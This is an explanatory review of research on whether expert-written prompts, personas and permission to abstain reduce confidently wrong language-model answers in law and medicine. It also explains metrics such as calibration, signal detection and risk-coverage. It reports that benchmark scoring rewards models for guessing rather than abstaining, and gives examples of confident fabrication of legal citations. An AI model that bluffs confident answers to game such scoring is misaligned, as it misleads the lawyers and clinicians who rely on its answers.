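# Does expert knowledge written into prompts reduce confidently wrong answers from language models?

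## Confidently wrong answers and the parts of an expert-written prompt

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond to a prompt, the text that a user or developer gives them. People who work in medicine, law, finance and science often put their expertise into prompts. They tell the model what kind of professional to act as, paste in rules, set the order in which to work through a case, and explain when to stop and ask. Here, an expert-written prompt means instructions that contain knowledge of a field and that someone trained in the field wrote or approved. People often write these prompts to get fewer answers that are wrong but sound certain.

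*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) contains an example of such an answer. Demir gave six language models a passage from a US court opinion that cited an earlier case, *In re Bernal*, and asked which of five holdings (points of law that a court decided) the court was citing it for. Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was a sixth option, "none of these". All six models picked the substitute.

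Nothing in that answer would warn a lawyer that it is wrong, because the holding is real and, like the passage, concerns remedies. Asking another of the six models would only have confirmed the mistake. If a model had chosen "none of these", the lawyer would have spent a few minutes looking the case up. A wrong citation can end up in a court filing, where opposing counsel, clerks or the judge have to catch it, and can lead to sanctions. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, which is the kind of mistake the six models made. In medicine too, according to the survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), excessive confidence in wrong answers leads users to rely on them too much.

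### Terms

A confident error is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt and no request for missing information. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it similarly and adds that the text is fluent, which makes hallucinations hard to spot. The two terms overlap, but a correct answer can also contain hallucinations. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedics exam, yet it fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, including some for answers it got right.

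Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, or asking for missing information first. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, so a model that answers 80 questions out of 100 and abstains on the rest has 80% coverage. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it isn't very useful.

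### Why models produce confident errors

Some errors come from gaps in what the model learned. Language models first train by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this stage produces errors even if the text contains no false statements. They related generating text to the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. A text-generating model can be used for that task by checking whether it gives a statement a high or a low probability. A well-calibrated model that rarely generated falsehoods would therefore also have to be good at this task. That is impossible for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, because no pattern lets the model work them out from other information.

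The result is a rough floor on the hallucination rate after this first stage of training, equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats it many times. Later training can push the rate below the floor, and the theorem describes a simplified world, not law reports or drug references. But expert fields are full of details that few texts mention. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had a law graduate check every legal authority that three older models (o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus) mentioned in their exam answers. The models invented or misquoted 66.9% of the precedents but only 14.8% of the laws. That fits the theory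 if individual rulings appear in fewer texts than statutes, but the study did not test whether they do.

In other cases the model has learned the fact but fails to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about it. To see whether it could use the fact, they asked about it out of context, in different wordings and in both directions (where did this band first play, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored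 but could not recall directly.

A model can fail to recall what it knows and still be certain of its answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that three small open models sometimes gave wrong answers with high certainty to questions that the same model could answer correctly when asked plainly. Methods for reducing hallucination that did well on average did disproportionately badly on these cases. Sometimes a model even states the relevant knowledge in its answer but doesn't base its conclusion on it. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 was asked whether scapular fixation, a shoulder operation, improves arm function in muscular dystrophy. It noted that no randomised trials existed, and then answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

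A third cause is the question itself. Patients' histories are often incomplete, and a model may fill the gap with something plausible. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a medical benchmark built to test this. Some of its questions ask for the result of a test that the patient's report never mentions. Another describes a man with blood in his urine and a history of oesophageal cancer, and asks what the tumour's "CRHI" would be and how it should guide treatment. No such index exists, and a good reply has to say so. The best model in the comparison, Claude 4 Sonnet, still had a hallucination rate of 29.1%. The questions are deliberate traps, so this rate does not estimate how often the model would be wrong in a clinic.

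Finally, training and testing reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from a guess and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of it wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Developers choose between versions of a model partly on such scores. The habit shows in ordinary use, too. When the same researchers asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different wrong expansions, and none of the chatbots asked for context. (One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great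 Britain.)

### How often confident errors occur

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) put 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams to five models and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. Wrong answers with a confidence above 80% made up 3.4% of all answers from GPT-5 and 18.0% from GPT-4o. The two models had similar accuracy (82.8% and 78.4%) and differed mainly in how many of their wrong answers came with high confidence, which was about one in five for GPT-5 and more than four in five for GPT-4o.

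The researchers then replaced the correct option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The rate of confident errors rose to 18.6% for GPT-5 and 42.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 chose the new option about half as often as GPT-4o did (19.2% against 38.2%). GPT-5 therefore picked more wrong answers but reported less confidence in them, so it looks safer than GPT-4o only if users check the reported confidence.

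Newer models have not always made fewer citation errors in legal drafting. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The rate of non-existent or mismatched citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates are lower bounds on citation errors because they exclude real cases cited for something they do not support.

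By late 2026 the strongest models had become much better at holding back when they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in six domains, including health and law. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, which means that of the questions it failed to get right, it answered 4% wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. Models still lack many of the tested facts, as the most accurate one, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of all questions correctly. *NitiBench+* (2026) found large differences between models. When 33 models cited Thai law from memory, the best almost never made up a section, while 14.9% of GLM 5.3 Flash's citations were invented. With a search tool, the rate of invented citations fell to zero or close to it for all 13 proprietary models.

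Noticing that the right answer is missing seems to be harder. When no listed holding was correct, the six models in Demir's experiment of October 2026 still picked one in 37.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 85.6% (GPT-4o-mini) of cases, with GPT-6 Luna at 67.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 81.1%. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on medical decisions, and most had trouble recognising a missing answer and using an option to abstain. However, Demir ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting, and Du and colleagues allowed no written reasoning. Neither experiment included the largest models of late 2026, which may do better.

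### The parts of a prompt

Prompts in expert fields usually combine several kinds of instruction. Choi and colleagues, for example, told their models to act as Japanese legal experts, specified the date of the law to apply, and in one condition supplied the text of the relevant statutes. The table below lists the parts of a prompt that a hospital pharmacist might write to check a new prescription against a patient's current medicines.

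| Part | Wording in the prompt | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Role label | "You are a hospital pharmacist." | It could steer the model towards what pharmacists know, or only towards how they sound. |
| Supplied facts and rules | "Clarithromycin strongly inhibits CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. Never approve the two together." | It could fill a gap in the model's training or spare it from having to recall the fact. |
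| Reasoning path | "List every medicine and dose. Note how the body clears each one. Check each pair against the rules. Only then give a verdict." | It could bring out knowledge that a quick answer would leave unused. |
| Checklist | "Confirm that you have the full medicine list, including over-the-counter products, and the patient's kidney and liver function." | It could expose a missing detail before the model commits to an answer. |
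| Permission to abstain | "If an item is missing, or you cannot settle whether a pair is safe, give no verdict and say what you need." | It could make the model hold back answers it would otherwise have guessed. |

A role label assigns the model an identity but adds no knowledge of the field. A reasoning path prescribes the steps, in order, that an expert would take to work through the problem. The parts matter in different cases. Suppose a patient takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin. The supplied rule gives the model the answer even if it never learned about the interaction. If the patient's notes say only "heart tablets", the rule doesn't help, and the result depends on whether the checklist and the permission to abstain get the model to ask which tablets. If the patient takes a drug that the rules leave out, the pharmacist is relying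 on the model's own knowledge, which the reasoning path may or may not draw out.

### Three ways for the error rate to fall

Suppose the pharmacist tries the prompt on 100 questions and confident errors drop from 30 to 15. The model may now get more answers right, withhold more answers, or give the same answers in more cautious words. The invented figures below show how each effect alone could produce the same drop.

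| | Right | Confident errors | Wrong, but with doubt expressed | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| More right answers | 85 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| More abstention | 62 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| Different wording | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The prompt made the model better at checking interactions only in the second row. In the third row, coverage fell to 77% because the model withheld eight answers that would have been right and fifteen that would have been wrong. A hospital might well accept this, since a pharmacist can look up the 23 cases. In the last row, the model chooses the same answers as before but expresses doubt about some of them. This helps the pharmacist decide which answers to check if the doubt falls mainly on the wrong ones, as it does in this example. If the model hedges right and wrong answers alike, the count of confident errors still falls, but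 the pharmacist can't use the hedging to decide what to check.

A real prompt can have all of these effects at once, and they can counteract each other. The clarithromycin rule may correct some answers, and the permission to abstain may lead the model to withhold others, while the role label may make the remaining mistakes sound more professional.

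## Measuring whether a prompt adds knowledge or only caution

A count of confident errors cannot separate these effects, even when only one of them is at work. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions under a plain prompt. It gets 700 right and 300 wrong, and it sounds sure every time. Four new prompts each cut the confident errors to 200:

- Prompt A supplies facts that the model lacked, so it now gets 800 right and 200 wrong.
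- Prompt B makes the model abstain on 150 questions. It would have got 100 of them wrong and 50 right, which leaves 650 right and 200 wrong.
- Prompt C makes the model abstain on a random third of the questions, which leaves about 467 right and 200 wrong.
- Prompt D changes none of the answers, but the model now hedges 100 of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answered questions |
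|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 700 | 300 | 100% | 30% |
| A | 800 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| B | 650 | 200 | 85% | 23.5% |
| C | 467 | 200 | 66.7% | 30% |
| D | 700 | 300 (100 hedged) | 100% | 30% |

Prompt A lowers the error rate without reducing the number of questions the model answers. Under prompt C, the model answers fewer questions, but each answer is as likely to be wrong as before. Prompt D's error rate also stays at 30%, because wrong answers still count as errors when they are hedged.

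Some published measures would mislead here if read alone. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. On this measure, the plain prompt and prompt A both score 100% because the model never abstains, while B scores 57% and C scores 38%. This makes C's random withholding look best and A's new knowledge appear to make no difference. Accuracy, which Artificial Analysis also reports, would reveal the problem.

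### Putting a price on wrong answers

Prompt B produces 50 fewer right answers and 100 fewer wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their paper on guessing, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed a scoring rule with an explicit penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the prompt.

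This penalty makes answering worthwhile only above the threshold. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from an answer, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, the value that Kalai and colleagues use in the journal version.)

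If L stands for the penalty, the prompts score as follows.

| Prompt | Total score | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 700 − 300L | 700 | 400 | −200 |
| A | 800 − 200L | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| B | 650 − 200L | 650 | 450 | 50 |
| C | 467 − 200L | 467 | 267 | −133 |

Prompt B beats the plain prompt once the penalty exceeds 0.5, because avoiding 100 errors then outweighs losing 50 right answers. Prompt C loses 233 right answers to avoid the same number of errors, so it beats the plain prompt only when the penalty exceeds about 2.33. Above that penalty, both prompts score below zero, so not using the model would be better than using either. Prompt A beats all the others at every penalty.

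Prompt D scores the same as the plain prompt if hedged answers count as wrong, but if they count as abstentions, it scores 700 − 200L and beats B at every penalty. Researchers need to decide how to count hedged answers before grading, or they can make a change of wording look like a gain.

In the journal version, Kalai and colleagues showed how much the scoring rule affects whether a real method looks useful. They had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. This cut errors but also lowered accuracy. When each question stated the scoring rule and answers were scored by it, the method beat the unmodified models at every error penalty tested. Even with the rule stated, all four unmodified models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

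### Separating discrimination from caution

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, doesn't require a penalty for wrong answers, which people will disagree about. It splits performance into discrimination (how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones) and the response criterion (how sure the model must be before it commits to an answer). *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) describes hallucination in these terms. A model may assert something false because it lacks the knowledge or because its criterion is too loose.

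Let H be the share of its right answers that a model commits to, and FA the share of its wrong answers that it commits to. (The letters stand for "hit" and "false alarm".) *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model commits to right and wrong answers at the same rate. A positive c means it tends to hold back, and a negative c means it tends to commit.

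Under prompt B, the model commits to 650 of the 700 answers that would be right (H = 0.929) and 200 of the 300 that would be wrong (FA = 0.667). This gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.95. Under prompt C, both shares are two-thirds, so d′ is 0 and c is about −0.43. The model is more cautious under C than under B, but it withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate.

A stricter criterion can greatly reduce the number of errors without changing d′. If d′ stayed at its value under B and c rose to 0, the model would commit to about 488 right answers and 91 wrong ones. Confident errors would fall by more than half compared with B, even though the prompt would have added no knowledge.

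The plain prompt gives no usable d′. The model commits to an answer on every question, so H and FA are both 1, z(1) is infinite, and the difference between z(H) and z(FA) is undefined. The model may be able to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, but its behaviour doesn't show it. Researchers often avoid infinite values by adding half a response to each count and one to each total. Here that would give a d′ of about 0.25, but only because there are more right answers than wrong ones. Prompt A has the same problem, so d′ can't reflect the 100 extra questions that the model now gets right.

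The output under prompt B doesn't show that 100 of the 150 withheld answers would have been wrong. To find that out, an experimenter has to ask the model the same questions under the plain prompt, or have it answer every question and decide separately whether to commit to each answer.

In the experiments so far, changes to a prompt have mostly moved the criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether an AI had written a text after being told that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Across 72 comparisons, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. In many of these comparisons, a model gave nearly the same answer to every text in at least one condition. In the 14 where this did not happen, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ in only three. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar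 pattern for refusals of unsafe requests. But these prompts supplied a base rate or a safety policy, not knowledge of a field, so an expert-written prompt could still raise accuracy or d′.

Newer models can differ from older ones in the same way. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured how well models that act on a user's behalf recognise tasks they should not carry out. d′ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives some sense of scale for prompt B's 1.0. d′ barely changed between two generations of DeepSeek models (1.27 to 1.32), but the newer model was clearly more inclined to act.

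Prompting a model to be cautious can also reduce its discrimination. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) used a system prompt to instruct two small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) to be conservative. They refused to answer 8–11% of the questions, but their criterion hardly moved, and their discrimination fell by 0.11 to 0.25 on a scale similar to d′. Larger models may well respond differently.

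The formulas assume that the model's evidence varies equally for right and wrong answers, but Cacioli found that it varied more for right answers in all 42 of his test conditions. When the variation is unequal, d′ can change even if only the criterion has moved. A small difference in d′ between two prompts with very different coverage is therefore weak evidence that one of them improved discrimination.

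### Grading the confidence figures

If a model states its confidence as a percentage, researchers can score those percentages too. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A perfect score on either measure is 0. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

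The table shows three ways in which the model could report its confidence under the plain prompt. Its answers are the same each time.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 98% for right answers, 92% for wrong ones | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1 |

Someone deciding which answers to check would want the confidence figures in the last row, because they pick out every error. Yet giving every answer 70% confidence scores better on both ECE and the Brier score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about ECE. Researchers increasingly report AUROC alongside these two measures, as in *CALIBER* (2026). But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so it doesn't show that a model is always wrong when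 it gives 92% confidence.

ECE and the Brier score also change when accuracy does. If the model's stated confidence is always 100%, prompt A lowers both scores from 0.30 to 0.20, although that confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Another disadvantage of ECE is that it depends on how the researchers draw the bins. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) preferred the Brier score, partly for this reason and partly because a model gets its best expected score only by stating its true confidence. They put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% right and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access got 70.5% right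 but scored almost the same, 0.105, because they could better tell which of their answers were doubtful.

Cacioli argues that ECE can favor the wrong model, but his evidence from comparing two models is mixed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a lower ECE than Mistral-7B-Instruct (0.089 against 0.112), while Mistral did better on his fitted measure of discrimination. However, Llama had the higher AUROC (0.773 against 0.713), and Mistral's fitted values changed a lot with the choice of bins. His results on temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, are more convincing. As he raised it, one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers better, with AUROC rising from 0.75 to 0.86. A prompt can also change a model's answers, so accuracy should be reported alongside any measure of discrimination.

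### How researchers read a model's confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods of estimating confidence into three families. The simplest asks the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "high confidence". This works with any model, but the stated confidence may partly reflect how the model has learned to talk. The second uses the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as it produced them, which companies that sell models often do not reveal. The third asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. This takes more computation, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

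Language models usually overstate their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested recent models from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a condition that buried the evidence they needed. The models gave 167 wrong answers, stating confidence above 80% for 120 of them and below 50% for only 15.

Confidence estimates that are too high can still rank answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The researchers removed unsuitable problems, leaving 87. The model's average estimate of its chances was 62%, but it settled only nine problems, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for estimating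 50% every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more included four of the nine successes. Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, and the model was predicting whether it would solve a problem, not judging an answer it had already given.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) suggests that some of the distortion arises when the model states its confidence. When a small forecasting model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a forecast was correct. The classifier and the stated confidence ranked the forecasts about equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.76, but the classifier had less than half the calibration error.

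A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence, and it improved both ECE and the Brier score. However, both scores can improve when an overconfident model only lowers all its confidence estimates, so the improvement does not show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

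Token probabilities (the probabilities a model assigns to the words or pieces of words it produces) are hard to compare across prompts because they depend on the prompt as well as the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text that came before them. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 when that text was just the question and 0.76 when it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models' stated confidence scored 0.70, which is better than token probability in the first case and worse in the second. Most of the difference between the two token probability scores came from changes to the instructions.

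An expert-written prompt also changes the text before the answer, so token probabilities may differ from those under a plain prompt even when the answers are identical. Computing the probabilities for both sets of answers after only the bare question would treat them more evenly, but probabilities computed that way barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

Experts who ask a model for its "level of confidence" should say what they mean, because in medicine and climate science the phrase often refers to the strength of the evidence, not the chance that the speaker is mistaken. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested whether models could judge the strength of evidence. They took statements from UN climate reports, removed the scientists' confidence labels, which ranged from "low" to "very high", and had models guess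 them. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the scientists 48.7% of the time, and most models guessed too high. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them 89.3% of the time, but it may have found the labels themselves, since the reports are public.

### Comparing prompts at the same coverage

The model answers different numbers of questions under prompts B and C, which makes the error rates hard to compare. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model makes far fewer errors and the second gives far more right answers, but these results don't show which is better at choosing when to abstain. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence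 was highest.

A risk-coverage curve addresses this problem. The experimenter gradually withholds the model's least confident answers and plots the error rate among the remaining answers (the risk) against the share of questions still answered (the coverage). The plain prompt's curve starts at 30% risk and full coverage, and it stays flat at 30% if the confidence figures don't predict which answers are correct. Prompt C lies on that flat line, while prompt B lies below it, with 23.5% risk at 85% coverage.

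Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. That area includes levels of coverage that nobody would accept in practice, such as 5%, at which a hospital tool would answer only one question in twenty. A curve can also be lower because the model gives better answers or because it ranks them better.

Zhang and colleagues split these two causes exactly. They compare the same questions before and after a change to the model. An error can disappear because the model now gets the question right or because it withholds its answer, and new errors can appear where it used to be right. If k is coverage and r₀ is the original error rate, then

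risk = r₀/k − G_ans − ((1 − k)/k) × G_dis

G_ans, the answering ability, is the number of corrected answers minus the number of newly wrong ones, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of unanswered questions that the model originally got wrong.

| Prompt | Coverage | G_ans | G_dis | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.10 | (nothing withheld) | 20% |
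| B | 85% | 0 | 0.67 | 23.5% |
| C | 66.7% | 0 | 0.30 | 30% |

Prompt C's 0.30 is what withholding answers at random gives when 30% of the answers are wrong. Prompt D changes no answers and withholds none, so its risk stays at 30%. To compare A with B fairly, the experimenter can have the model withhold 150 answers under A as well. Even if it picked them at random, 170 of the remaining 850 answers would be wrong, which is still only 20%.

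G_ans is a net figure, so Prompt A's 100 extra right answers could come from 100 corrections and no new mistakes, or from 180 corrections and 80 new mistakes. A hospital would want to know which, because the new mistakes may fall on questions its staff had come to trust the model to answer.

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain by giving them 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with withholding the original models' least confident answers, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. When they measured confidence by token probability, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When they measured it by how far repeated answers agreed in meaning, 85% were wrong, about the same as TruthRL's 84%. TruthRL still had the lower error rate at the same coverage, but mainly because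 the training had also taught the models to answer more questions correctly, not because they judged better when to abstain.

The comparison works for prompts too. To decide whether prompt B is worth using, a hospital could ask the model each question several times under the plain prompt and withhold its answers to the 150 questions where they agree least. If 100 of those answers are wrong, prompt B does no better than this simple cut-off. If prompt B leaves fewer errors than the cut-off does, the hospital can use the formula to tell whether prompt B corrected answers or picked better ones to withhold. The hospital would still need a control prompt of similar length and layout to find out whether the expert knowledge in prompt B made the difference.

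## Telling the model that it is an expert

A role label, which researchers often call a persona, is the weakest form of expertise in a prompt. It doesn't suggest any answer, unlike a statement that an expert favours one. If "You are a hospital pharmacist" makes a model more accurate, the knowledge must already be in the model.

A language model's training text includes pharmacology textbooks as well as forum posts by people who are guessing. Telling the model that it is an expert might make it continue as a textbook would. This could bring out facts that the model has stored but can't reliably recall, which Calderon and colleagues found to be common. Accuracy should then rise, and naming the right field should help more than naming the wrong one. Alternatively, the model may copy only how experts sound. It would use more technical terms and perhaps express more certainty, but choose the same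 answers, and its mistakes would be harder to spot.

### Effects on accuracy

In an early study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) found that adding personas to system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, did not improve accuracy across 2,410 factual questions and four families of models. Personas can still change how a model behaves. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and found that behaviour varied more between personas than between 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant".

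Savir Basil, Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School ran a more demanding test in *Playing Pretend* (December 2025). According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, they gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from the GPQA Diamond test and 300 similarly hard ones from MMLU-Pro, covering science, engineering and law. The models answered without a persona, as an expert in the question's field, as an expert in another field, or as someone with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler.

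Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, and matching the role to the subject made little difference. The few gains were small and limited to particular models. An expert role from the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and a toddler role lowered it in four of the six models.

Models given the wrong role sometimes refused to answer because of their supposed lack of expertise, in some cases more than 10 times in 25 attempts. Such refusals reduce confident errors, but they depend on the role rather than on how likely the answer is to be wrong. They may therefore have much the same effect as prompt C, which withheld right and wrong answers at the same rate.

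In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at whether the expert's field matters, using nine open models and 27 tasks. A fixed label for each task, such as "You are an expert in biology", gave no significant gain on average. Labels that a model wrote for each individual question gave small gains. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each step towards a narrower speciality, for example from history to ancient history to Minoan civilization. But a label that specific also gives the model information about the question's topic. Moving from an unrelated field to a related one, or from there to the right one, added only about 0.2 points per step. If labels worked by steering models towards expert text, a closer field should raise accuracy by more than that.

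Irrelevant details sometimes had a larger effect. Giving a model a name or a favourite colour lowered its score by almost 30 points with the worst of the twelve names or six colours. This exaggerates the usual effect, but irrelevant personas also lowered scores on average. A change in accuracy after adding a role may therefore have nothing to do with expertise.

Labels seem better at suppressing knowledge than adding it. The toddler role is one example, and in *Principled Personas* the largest Llama and Gemma models often did worse when the persona had less education. A plausible reason is that developers already train chat models to give the best answer they can, so an expert label has little to improve.

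### Longer personas

Some users write a whole paragraph about the expert. Anthropic's older guide *Give Claude a role* recommended specific and detailed roles. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested personas of different lengths on six open models, most with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their shortest mathematics persona was "You are a mathematician." The longest, about 150 tokens, listed branches of mathematics, told the model to double-check every calculation and warned of common mistakes such as sign errors.

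On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. Some written answers also got worse. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a mathematics persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one.

Long personas did better where format, tone or refusals mattered. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks that a model judge scored out of 10, they raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Each category had only ten questions. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured format that suited the judge, not to new facts. A long "safety monitor" persona also raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on prompts designed to trick models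 into giving harmful answers, about twice the gain from the short version.

The researchers then built PRISM, a method for keeping the gains from personas without the losses. A model answers questions with and without a persona, then compares the two answers twice, in both orders. If the persona's answer wins both times, it is used to train a small add-on to the model. A separate gate learns when to turn on the add-on. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned it on for 73–78% of safety prompts but only about 6% of MMLU questions. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, mostly because the gate kept the persona's influence out.

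The drop on MMLU is weaker evidence against calling the model an expert than it seems. This table shows accuracy for the five models in the paper's main comparison.

| Model | No persona | Matched persona | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
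| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

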